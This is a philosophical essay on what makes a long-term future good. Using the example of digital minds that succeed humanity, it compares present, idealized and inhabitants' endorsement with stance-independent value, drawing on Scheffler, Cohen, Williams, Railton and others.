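# Whose approval makes a long-term future good? Present wishes, idealized reflection and value independent of both

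## What it means to judge a long-term future

People who think about the long-term future, meaning the centuries and millennia ahead, often judge one course of history to be better than another. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a judgment true, and much of the disagreement is about whose approval counts, if anyone's does. In one imagined future, a thousand years from now, nearly all minds are digital, running on computers instead of in brains. They have no families, spend their time in forms of experience for which we have no words, and say they would not trade their lives for ours. Biological humanity has ended because, over many generations, people gradually chose not to have children.

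The story contains no war or coercion, and none of the digital minds complains. Many people will still feel that something has gone badly wrong. Others will think a world full of contented minds is a good legacy for our species. Both camps need a standard for judging the future if they are to do more than trade reactions, and four kinds recur in the literature.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is present endorsement, by which a future is good if people alive now would approve of it, given their current values and information. The digital future probably does badly by this standard, since most people care about families and would rather humanity did not end. But that is a prediction about how people would answer a survey, and their answers would depend heavily on the wording. "Humanity dies out" and "the minds that come after us live as they please" both describe the example accurately,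 but respondents would react to them differently.

Actual wishes can also rest on ignorance. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. Such cases lead many philosophers towards idealized endorsement, the approval that people would give if their information, reasoning or character were improved in some way. A critic of the digital future might approve of it if she knew what it was like to have those nameless experiences, or she might find them hollow. Nobody can run this test, and a critic who had gained enough knowledge to take it may no longer much resemble her original self.

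Sobel's subject is well-being, or what is good for the person who does the wanting, but a world a thousand years away is not good or bad for anyone alive today in any ordinary sense. Judging that world by idealized endorsement requires asking what people would want for a world they will never see. It also requires deciding what to do when their idealized wishes differ. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for combining the idealized wishes of all humanity, is meant to address this second problem.

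Inhabitants' endorsement is the approval of those who live in the future in question. The digital minds in the example say they are happy with their lot, which seems to meet this standard, but the last biological humans were inhabitants too. If they grew old in emptying towns and grieved over it, their disapproval also counts. People could also engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, as Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future. Preferences engineered in this way may deserve less weight, or none.

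The remaining standard is stance-independent value, which does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* counts any attitude as a stance, "whether actual or counterfactual", which includes what people would think after perfect reflection as well as what they think today. All the inhabitants of a future could therefore agree about its value and be wrong. Judging the digital future by this standard also requires a view about which things have value. The future may be superb if only the quality of conscious experience matters, but if friendship and knowledge matter too, much depends on whether minds without families still have friends and whether they still understand anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. On one theory of well-being, these beings would be an excellent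 use of resources, but on another, their world would have lost almost everything of value.

Stance-independent value can still depend on minds. Pleasure and pain exist only in minds, and a person can consistently hold that a universe without minds would have no value. She would still regard the fact that pleasure is good as stance-independent, because she thinks it would hold even if everyone thought otherwise.

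### How good a future is, and who may bring it about

How good a future would be is a different question from who may bring it about and with whose consent. People often argue as if answering the first, the value question, settled the second, the permission question.

The value question is a matter of degree. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using gambles. On their scale, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. They define extinction as the human population going to zero without a morally valuable successor to replace it, so the digital future does not count as extinction if its minds matter morally.

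A future's place on that scale doesn't determine what anyone may do to bring it about. Suppose that a world government had secretly sterilised the population to make room for digital minds, and that the year 3000 looked exactly as it does in the original story. Whatever is good about the digital minds' lives would still be good, but the government would have had no right to act as it did. In the original story, each couple that had no children acted within its rights. Those choices may add up to a great loss, but nobody had the right to prevent it by force.

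Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the slide from the value question to the permission question the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to the government that rules them, and Estlund argues that expertise cannot substitute for that consent, partly because other people may not accept that the expert is one. Even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, that does not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund's earlier *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) makes the same argument against the idea that economists should have more votes because they know best. A decision can also be legitimate even though its result is bad.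 In Estlund's jury example, a properly conducted trial binds jailers and would-be vigilantes, within limits, even when the jury gets the verdict wrong.

If Estlund is right, even someone who knew for certain that the digital future was the best one available would not thereby gain the right to impose it. A consequentialist, by contrast, thinks the right act is whichever has the best consequences, so she would judge whether imposing that future is permissible by how good the consequences would be, counting the harm that coercion does. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave the matter open, noting that a moral view can put a value on every outcome without always recommending the best one.

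The distinction between permission and value matters most for present endorsement. People who complain that nobody asked them are objecting to a lack of permission, and their complaint may be fair even if the future would be wonderful. If they object that the future would contain nothing worth having, they are disputing its value, and that objection would stand even if everyone had voted for it.

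### Approval that makes a future good and approval that is a sign of it

The digital minds' approval could matter because it makes their future good, or because it is evidence that the future is good for some other reason. Sobel draws this contrast for well-being. He writes that on a subjective account, a person's desires ground the truth about what is good for her and do not merely track it.

He reports an example of the difference from the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery or clean its mechanism because there is a correct time and the watch may be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and wanting accuracy would give nobody a reason to improve the watch.

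If we treat the digital minds' contentment as evidence, we can ask how reliable they are as witnesses. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two ways of living by consulting competent judges, people fully acquainted with both. It is not clear that anyone qualifies here, since the digital minds know their own lives and perhaps know ours from archives, while we know only ours. Their reports of contentment also tell us very little if they would have made them whatever their lives were like.

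If the same contentment is what makes the future good, most of these questions no longer arise, because there is no independent fact for the witnesses to get wrong. A defender of this position can still insist that only informed approval counts, but she must then explain why information matters when there is nothing for the approval to be right about. Someone who believes in stance-independent value doesn't have this problem, because she can treat imagining what her better-informed self would approve of as the best way she has to find out what is good.

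### Realism, anti-realism and subjectivism

Which of these roles approval can play depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks. This stronger, "robust" version is the one that matters in disputes about the far future, because someone could accept the weaker version and still identify the good with whatever satisfies the desires we want to have.

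Moral anti-realism is the denial of robust realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three views. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements do not aim at truth. Error theorists hold that they do, but that nothing in the world makes them true. Non-objectivists hold that there are moral facts but that these depend on us, as a diamond's price does, unlike its being made of carbon.

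Subjectivism is the non-objectivist view that things are good because some subject favours them, or would favour them after idealization. (Some philosophers reserve the word for the narrower thesis that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing".) A subjectivist accepts that people value things but, as Barry Stroud explains in a lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, denies that they can be correct or incorrect in valuing them, in the way they can be about the facts. Subjectivists who idealize soften this a little, since they can say that a person's present wishes fall short of what she would want if she knew more.

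If approval makes a future good, then present people's endorsement, idealized endorsement and endorsement by the future's inhabitants are all subjectivist standards in the broad sense. They differ over whose attitudes count and under what conditions. Value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes requires robust realism. An error theorist would say the digital future is neither good nor bad, though she might still fight to prevent it.

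### Impartial and stance-independent

Impartiality concerns whose interests get weight, which is a separate question from whether value depends on anyone's attitudes. Bernard Gert defines a person as impartial towards a group in a certain respect if it makes no difference to her actions in that respect which members of the group benefit or suffer harm, a definition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality. A claim that someone is impartial therefore has to specify both the group and the respect. Somebody could be impartial between humans of different centuries while favouring humans over digital minds. An impartial standard for judging futures has to be wider, giving no being extra weight because of its time, its species or its relation to the judge.

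An anti-realist can accept such a standard. She may think that all value comes from what people care about, and herself care about every mind that can suffer, digital or not. A realist can also think partiality justified. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, describes an Aristotelian tradition that defends partiality by appeal to the character traits, including those involved in friendship, that people need to develop their distinctively human potential. A realist in that tradition might hold, as a fact about value, that humans have reason to prefer a human future. *Moral Anti-Realism* describes a related case in which a person who believes that different duties apply to different castes can add that this is how the universe objectively is.

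So we can't tell whether someone is a realist from the fact that she rejects the digital future out of loyalty to humanity, or welcomes it out of equal concern for all minds.

### Why a long horizon sharpens the dispute

Over short periods, the standards usually lead to the same judgement. When a town plans a hospital, the people who approve the plan are largely the people who will use the building, and they can change their minds when they learn more. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe something similar about theories of well-being. Today, the choice between valuing pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods makes little practical difference, because money, education and health usually help on any of these theories. For a civilisation that can design new kinds of beings, the theories' recommendations are likely to differ.

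Unless some people live for a thousand years, present endorsement and inhabitants' endorsement of a future that distant will come from entirely different people, and values will have had time to change. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid social ranks, and that often even the victims did not find these obviously wrong. Another change in values that large over the next millennium would not be surprising. Judged by present endorsement, it would count against the future to the extent that people now would dislike the result, while judged by stance-independent value, it would matter whether the new values were better. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry both that a society might keep early twenty-first-century values and miss vast moral progress,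 and that its values might drift until they are worthless.

Present choices may also shape who judges the future. Parents and schools have always influenced the next generation's values, but someone designing a mind could control its values much more precisely. Some of the relevant decisions may come early. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first wave of settlement beyond Earth would capture essentially all the resources civilisation will ever have, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. The first generation able to lock in its values might also do so after barely reflecting on them.

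In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's scenarios, society gives digital beings full rights, their population grows faster than the human one, and they soon hold most of the voting power. If human values are distinctively important, nearly everything worthwhile might then be lost through lawful elections. If society instead treats digital beings as software that humans own, it may gravely wrong most of the minds in existence. The choice between these policies also helps determine which beings will later exist to approve of it.

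## Judging the future by what people now would endorse

Approval from beings who exist because of today's choices is a weak check on those choices. People alive now are better judges in one respect, because the future they are judging did not form their values. They are also the ones who have to act.

The claim that present values have authority over the future can be strong or modest. On the strong version, a future is good only to the extent that people alive now would endorse it. On the modest version, what people value gives them reasons to want some futures and resist others, and impartial value can outweigh those reasons but not cancel them. Someone who holds the modest version can admit that a digital future would be better than any human one and still think she has good reason to mourn humanity, or to work against its disappearance. The strong version rules out this position, because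 it holds that a future is not good if people now would reject it. The best-known arguments for giving present values a special role support the modest version far better than the strong one.

### What people already care about

Many philosophers explain concern for future generations by impartial beneficence, arguing that we should help future people because their welfare counts as much as ours and there may be a great many of them. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons for concern come instead from our existing attachments and a disposition to conserve what we value.

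In a review, the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the book's four kinds of reason. Reasons of interest arise because much of what we do gets its value partly from there being people after us. A philosopher, for instance, does not want to write only for herself. Reasons of love come from love of humanity, since anyone who loves something is likely to be distressed by the prospect of its destruction. Reasons of valuation concern the other things that would vanish with us, such as beautiful singing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us and the value of our own lives depends on their coming to exist.

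These reasons favour existing things because of what valuing involves. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) explains Scheffler's view that valuing a thing requires attachment to it, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that nobody can be acquainted with what does not yet exist. A couple may look forward to a second child, but they cannot yet love that child as they love the first. If Scheffler is right, a preference for existing things is part of valuing anything, and careful thought would not remove it.

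The four kinds of reason do not all support welcoming a digital future. A scientist whose work the digital minds will continue has much the same reason of interest to welcome them as to welcome human successors, and perhaps the same reason of reciprocity. But love of humanity gives her no reason to welcome them, and the family celebrations will be gone. Her reason to want successors is therefore partly separate from her reason to want them to be human.

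How much people care about posterity is harder to establish. In an earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler used the plot of *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile and the last generation despairs. He observed that nobody treats the eventual death of everyone now alive as a catastrophe, yet we would treat the infertility as one. He inferred that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, shows that this doesn't follow. In the story, the living will die and nobody will replace them, and the combination may be what is so terrible. Hiller compares a desert walker who carries a dozen apples and a dozen oranges but no water. The walker can survive losing either fruit but not both, yet this doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples. The analogy undermines Scheffler's ranking, but not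 the more modest observation that many people are attached to humanity's future.

Greaves's more basic objection is that Scheffler mostly describes the fact that we care, so the question "Why worry about future generations?" is just replaced by "Why love humanity?" If reasons of interest are about making our own lives go better, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much attention when the welfare of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in posterity's survival partly because posterity matters to us. Greaves replies that this leaves nothing distinctive, only the claim that future generations matter and that decent people recognise this and so come to care about them.

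Her account works well when attachment and impartial value favor the same outcome, but less well for the digital future, where they may not. A father can explain why children in general matter without explaining why he would run into a fire for his own child, and most of us don't think his love depends on having that explanation. Love of humanity might be similar. If so, it would still give people reasons to favor humanity even when an impartial assessment went against it.

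### Keeping a valuable thing and getting the most value

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, reached a similar position without giving up his socialism. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when a more valuable replacement is available. Besides caring how much value a thing contains, a person can value it as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to her. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to shape.

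Suppose somebody happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, which Nebel quotes, she has treated the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". She should have cared about the statue itself, and the small gain in beauty in the world doesn't make up for her failure to do so.

Cohen does not claim that we must never replace anything. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, expresses the bias as an inequality. Let *x* be the intrinsic value of the existing thing, *y* that of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing has because it is the particular thing it is. Replacement is then justified only if

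*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

In the digital future, every human being lives out her life, but the species, the family and the practices that only creatures like us carry on disappear. Suppose that continued human history would be worth 100 units and the digital alternative 105. A person who cares only about the total should choose the digital history and regret nothing. If humanity has 20 units of particular value, Cohen's bias favours staying human, because a gain of 5 is too small to outweigh that. A digital history worth 125 would justify the change, but there would still be a loss to regret.

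Individual capacities can matter in the same way. Nebel imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure while becoming better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. He thinks the loss would be regrettable even if they felt better overall. Likewise, even if the digital minds' nameless experiences were better than ours, the disappearance of ours could still matter.

Consequentialists can accept some of this. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can count historical significance as a source of value in its own right. Humanity's long past would then raise the value of a human future above 100, and keeping humanity might maximise value after all. But consequentialists who only maximise value cannot say that an existing thing has a claim on us beyond the value already counted in the total.

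Cohen's argument is also difficult to apply to the far future, because it is most persuasive when the replacement is only slightly better. Greaves gives ten million billion as a fairly conservative estimate of the expected number of future people. If a digital civilisation could support many times more good lives than a human one, a fixed bias of 20 units would make almost no difference to the comparison. The bias might grow with the value of what already exists, but Bader notes that Cohen leaves open what determines its size. In a passage quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a Crooked Timber blog post, Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth he defends when it conflicts with other truths.

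Bader also considers what happens after the replacement, when the digital minds' civilisation has particular value too. Looking ahead, we compare humanity's 120 units, including our bias, with the digital minds' 105 and lament the change. Somebody looking back from the year 3000 would add perhaps 20 units to the digital side as well, and would have nothing to lament. The same bias would then make it wrong to replace the digital minds with biological humans for a small gain. If particular value is meant to be a fact about how good a history is, it is odd that the judgement should reverse once the replacement has happened.

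Scheffler's version handles this better because it ties the reasons to whoever has the attachment. We have reason to keep humanity going, and the digital minds would later have reason to keep their own world going, without contradiction. These reasons no longer determine which history is better, but the modest version requires only that they be reasons for us.

Nebel offers a third account, on which we should preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when preserving it is good for it. This explains why nobody needs to make a chalk drawing last for ever. Whether it gives us reason to preserve humanity depends on whether a species has a good of its own, distinct from the good of its members. If every couple in the example did better by having no children, a defender of humanity would have to say that their choices were still bad for humanity. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems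 and friendships can fare well or badly, so he could say the same of humanity.

### Williams on loyalty to humanity

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams denies that attachment to humanity needs justification from outside human life. His first premise is that there is no cosmic point of view. Renaissance humanists thought human beings were splendidly important in the scheme of things, and Luther thought their fallen state was of absolute importance. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how tiny we are in a vast universe, and seems to have thought we had failed some test of cosmic significance. Williams replies that there is no such test to pass or fail.

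The second premise is that human beings can still be important to us. People who rush to rescue strangers from a burning building, knowing only that human beings are inside, may be acting simply because the strangers are fellow humans. They need not believe that humans matter more than other creatures in an absolute sense.

Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams's third premise is that it has a different structure. Racists and sexists who had to defend themselves seldom thought "he's black" or "she's a woman" was enough. They added claims about intellectual or moral weakness, which were false and helped sustain the system. "It's a human being" works as a reason without such additions. People know that humans have language and cumulative technology, but they don't usually cite these facts when deciding whom to pull out of a fire.

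Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher Williams mainly has in mind, thinks we should consider each individual's actual characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those characteristics should count when humanity does not. One answer is that we admire them, but we also care about human beings, so the same reason would make humanity count. Another is that a world containing them is simply better, but that again relies on the cosmic point of view.

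A utilitarian may say instead that suffering is what ultimately matters, and that an ideal observer, equally affected by all of it, would correct our partial sympathies. Williams takes this model more literally than its defenders do. He argues that feeling every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable, and that anyone who truly acted on it would annihilate the planet. He thinks we should extend our sympathies, including to animals, but that doing so is already a human disposition. His literal reading of the model is probably the weakest step in his argument, because a utilitarian can treat suffering everywhere as equally bad without trying to feel it all.

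Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to one's species. Williams says we already use this ethical concept all the time, and rarely spell it out only because no other creature on Earth can make the rival appeal.

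In the last version of the story, the aliens know our history well and conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform, so things in this part of the universe will never be better until we are gone. Williams argues that a believer in universal moral principles who was reluctant to agree could not be sure that her reluctance was anything more than another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that stage is "Which side are you on?" He does not claim that wise aliens would have to reach this conclusion about us, or that every believer in universal moral principles would have to agree with them.

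The story is persuasive partly because the aliens remove us by force. A person could grant that the universe would be better without us and still deny that the aliens may remove us, because, as Estlund argues, being right does not give anyone authority over others. Without the force, the story is close to the original digital future, where there is no enemy to resist. Many people would still feel loyal to humanity, but they might be less sure what that loyalty requires of them. The story gives good support to the claim that loyalty to humanity doesn't need an impartial justification, but little to the claim that a world without us would be worse. Williams doesn't make the second claim, and he rejects the point of view from which such a verdict would be absolute.

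Species loyalty also looks less attractive when another species acts on it at our expense. The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002), a commentary on Williams's idea, observes that the invaders in the film *Independence Day* seem to live peacefully together on their mother ship while they plunder planets. If loyalty to one's own kind needs no further defence, neither does the invaders' loyalty to theirs. Williams comes close to accepting this when he quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who held that the tiger attacking him was in the right and that he was also in the right to strike it down.

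Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu complains, among other things, that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. That complaint would be decisive if loyalty had to rest on some merit in its object, but people don't love their sisters because the sisters earned it. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on internalism, a disputable view that ties a person's reasons to the motivations she already has. This objection has more force against the strong version of Williams's position, which holds that only our attachments give us reasons, than against the modest version, which holds that they give us reasons but doesn't claim that nothing else does.

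### Three objections

People now disagree about which future to endorse. Eric Dietrich would be delighted by the digital future. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, he argues that the best thing that could happen to humans, and to the rest of life on Earth, would be for us to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Scheffler is aware that his "we" does not cover everyone. Hiller quotes him as describing tendencies that are familiar "even if not universal", but complains that Scheffler sets aside the many people who believe in a supernatural afterlife.

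This is a serious problem for the strong version. If a good future needs everybody's endorsement, hardly any future is good, and if it needs only a majority's, the value of the year 3000 could change when the next generation's opinions do. The modest version can let reasons vary from person to person and can also explain why Dietrich should hesitate. Nebel says that he does not value opera, Christianity or Slavic literature, but that he would still be wrong to let them perish if he could easily prevent it. Dietrich might likewise have some reason to spare what billions of others love, even if he does not value it himself.

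Present values can also rest on factual mistakes. Williams's case against racism depends partly on racists' claims being false, so he can hardly insist that we defer to every value people have. His best reply is that loyalty to humanity is unusually hard to undermine in this way. If the reason "it's a human being" does not depend on beliefs about human superiority, correcting those beliefs will not undermine it.

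That reply defends people's love of humanity better than it defends their judgement of the alternative. A critic of the digital future may assume that minds without families would be lonely, because humans without families often are. If the digital minds have close companions, she is wrong about the future she rejects, even if her love of humanity is sound. Once she agrees to discount judgements that depend on such errors, her test is no longer what people actually approve of, but what they would approve of if they knew better. A defender of the modest version can accept this correction because she never claimed that approval settles the matter, but it replaces the standard on which the strong version relies.

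The remaining objection is that people in any earlier age could have used the same reasoning to freeze their own values. A Roman slaveholder was attached to his way of life and would have disliked the prospect of abolition. Whether past generations would have endorsed later moral change is partly a historical question, but one society that would not have is enough to support the objection.

Part of the reply is that, as Nebel formulates Scheffler's principle, we have reason to preserve what we value only if it is worth valuing, and slavery is not. The Roman might still have had a reason to hope that Latin would survive as a spoken language, and it is not absurd to think that its passing was a loss. But that reason would not have entitled him to impose Latin on everyone forever. Nebel himself finds it implausible that we should stay loyal to what we first valued no matter how much we and it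 have changed.

Scheffler adds that conserving something need not mean keeping it unchanged. In the last of the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2015 Lectures*, from which the book grew, he argued that human history is one of experiment and innovation, so sustaining humanity partly means sustaining its unpredictable creativity. On this view, a person who loves humanity can welcome art forms and ways of life that she would not understand. It is harder to say whether she could count the digital minds as another human innovation or only as what came after humanity.

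Someone who holds the strong version can't fully use any of these replies. If approval makes things good, there is no independent fact about whether a thing is worth valuing, and the Roman's approval looks as authoritative as ours. A defender can stipulate that "we" means people alive now, so that slavery was bad in Rome because we reject it, whatever the Romans thought. But people in 2300 can use "we" the same way to judge us, and if they reject something we cherish, neither side can say that the other has overlooked anything.

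## Judging by what a fully informed person would want

It is easier to make progress in a dispute about the future if one side may have overlooked something. Theories of idealized endorsement allow for this, because a person's present wants can rest on mistakes. Philosophers developed these theories as accounts of individual well-being, and Loeb (1995) called them "enormously popular" in that role.

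### Confronting desires with the facts

In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a person repeatedly confronts one of her desires with the facts, as vividly as she can, in a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) describes her as drawing on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and attending to every piece of information that could make a specific difference to what she wants. Brandt wanted the process to be value-free, so nobody may influence her with praise or rewards. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. In the definition that Murphy (1999) quotes, something belongs to her welfare only if she would want it if she were fully rational.

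Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he has avoided all dogs since. If he thought often enough about how rarely dogs bite, his aversion might fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational. If the man also loves the sea, that love would probably survive anything he learned about it, and so would not count as irrational.

Brandt's therapy works by conditioning as much as by argument, which troubles some critics. Adrian Piper objects in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that a therapy for undoing childhood associations separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational from irrational ones. Her book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, also quotes Brandt's clarification that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would diminish it. A phobia that began for a silly reason therefore passes the test if repeated exposure would not weaken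 it.

Someone who recoils from the digital future because a film frightened her as a child might lose that fear in Brandt's therapy. But the procedure would not give her the facts most likely to change her view, because the science of her day can't establish what the digital minds' nameless experiences are like, or even whether such minds would feel anything.

### An adviser who knows everything about you

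Peter Railton lifted that restriction in an article also called *Moral Realism* (1986). Take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about his own constitution, history and circumstances and the laws that govern them. Call the result A+. Railton does not ask A+ what he now wants for himself. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation. Roughly,

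X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ to be in A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels, and milk would upset his stomach and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows that Lonnie wouldn't enjoy clear fluids much but that they would quickly help him, even with his homesickness. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie, whatever he craves.

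Becoming fully informed changes what a person needs, which is a problem for the simpler theory that Lonnie's good is whatever he would want for himself if he were fully informed. A+ has no more knowledge to gain, but A may need knowledge badly. Michael Smith, adapting an example from Gary Watson, describes a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and feels like hitting his opponent in the face with the racket. A fully rational version of him would have no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. But the actual player might lose control if he went near his opponent, so the rational version, as an adviser rather than an example to copy, would tell him to leave the court.

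The same problem arises for the far future. A person who knew everything might find a civilisation devoted to discovery rather pointless, since she would have nothing left to discover. As an adviser, she has to consider people who still have things to find out.

Even the adviser form goes wrong for some desires. A man, A, might want above all never to become less intelligent than he has been, and would rather die than decline. He could keep this desire however much he learned. But A+ is vastly more intelligent than A, so for A+, being in A's place would be the decline he dreads, and he would want A to die even if nothing in A's life were bad. Railton warned more generally that idealizing someone may disturb the psychology we are trying to measure. He said that his account needed a "perturbation theory" to correct for this, but he did not provide one.

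That gap matters a good deal when the adviser is judging the digital future. A human adviser might need capacities far beyond ours to understand what the digital minds experience, and she might then regard ordinary human life much as we regard severe brain damage. If she recommended the digital future for that reason, her advice would result from her expanded capacities, and we might learn little from it about which world people like us have reason to prefer.

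On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus wishes him to have them. Lonnie-Plus has that wish because he sees those facts. Railton compares the wish to an ideally informed physicist's estimate of the probability that a lump of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The laws of physics explain her estimate, not the reverse.

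Those facts concern a particular individual, so Railton calls this value relational. He says that it is human value, which exists only because humans do, and he expects people who are built differently to have different interests. He accepts that for some people, cruel or philistine pursuits may therefore be part of their good. He would rather call such pursuits morally or aesthetically bad than deny that anyone could flourish by them. This is a sensible view of one person's welfare, but it is less helpful for judging a future, where the question is usually whether the cruelty would make the world worse.

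Lonnie can also learn by trial and error, which a civilisation choosing its long-term future cannot do. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys some 7-Up and feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever knowing why. Railton thinks that trial and error tends to bring our wants closer to our interests, though unreliably. The gradual end of biological humanity would happen only once, so the people who chose it could not compare the result with an alternative and try again.

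### Imagination, agreement and impartiality

David Lewis thought the important improvement was in imagination. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it, so an addict who wishes he could be rid of his craving desires the drug without valuing it. Sobel points out that Lewis doesn't require the ideal judge to know every truth, only to imagine accurately. A critic of the digital future could therefore be ignorant of most of its history and technology, provided that she could imagine living in it. (Nick Bostrom relies on Lewis's theory when he argues that posthuman ways of life may already be valuable for us.)

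Lewis's "we" allows different populations to have different values, but Michael Smith's theory leaves less room for this. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that what a person has reason to do in a situation is what she would want herself to do there if she were fully rational, with all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and coherent desires. He also holds that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. Smith thinks our ordinary talk of reasons presupposes this convergence, so without it there would be no reasons of the kind we talk about. Railton's theory allows that two well-informed people who differ over the digital future may simply have different interests. But if two people still differed after becoming fully rational, Smith's theory implies that neither would have had a reason, in the ordinary sense, to favour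 one side.

Smith is partly betting that argument can produce this convergence, and Joe Carlsmith, among others, doubts that different ways of idealizing a person would give the same result. Jaffro makes a different objection in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* He denies that finding an act morally desirable is a response in the way that seeing a colour is, because a responsible agent weighs several moral considerations before she responds.

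In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no particular interests or passions, is consistent and is otherwise normal. Unlike Lonnie-Plus, who pays special attention to Lonnie's stomach because it is the one he would have, Firth's observer pays it the same attention as anyone else's. The idea goes back to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, and Smith's work is still a source for such theories. In *Nir Ben-Moshe's new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality*, Cheng (2026) interviews Ben-Moshe, whose forthcoming book uses Smith to connect human psychology with the possibility of a universal morality.

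Firth's observer looks better suited than Railton's adviser to judging civilisations, since nobody alive now will have needs of their own in the year 3000 for an adviser to consider. But the observer is impartial because he has no particular attachments, so he has no special love of humanity. Suppose he approves of the digital future. A woman who loves humanity can accept that he has made no mistake about the facts and still ask why the approval of a stranger who shares none of her loyalties should move her. Her own fully informed self, Railton's A+, would still love humanity if that love survived the facts. This gives her a reason to heed A+'s advice that she lacks for the observer's approval, but the advice may reflect only what she already loved.

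### One mind and many lives

All these theories need a judge who knows what the options are like, and some philosophers doubt that such a judge is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of the examples, which he recalls in a later article, is a person's first kiss. It could happen in many different ways, and a fully informed adviser should know what each would be like for her. But an adviser who has lived through several can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

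An adviser could get the necessary experience in two obvious ways. She could live every life in turn and remember them all, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Earlier lives would then not affect later ones, but she would end up with the memories of thousands of incompatible characters. She might go insane, and it is unclear whose preferences she would be expressing when she compared the lives.

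Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate our options from anywhere other than "the standpoints of the lives with which they present us". A person's character affects what she can appreciate. A devout person may understand life in a monastery from the inside but not a gambler's life, and a gambler may have the opposite difficulty. To grasp both lives, an adviser seems to need both characters at once. An adviser without any character would have no reactions to report.

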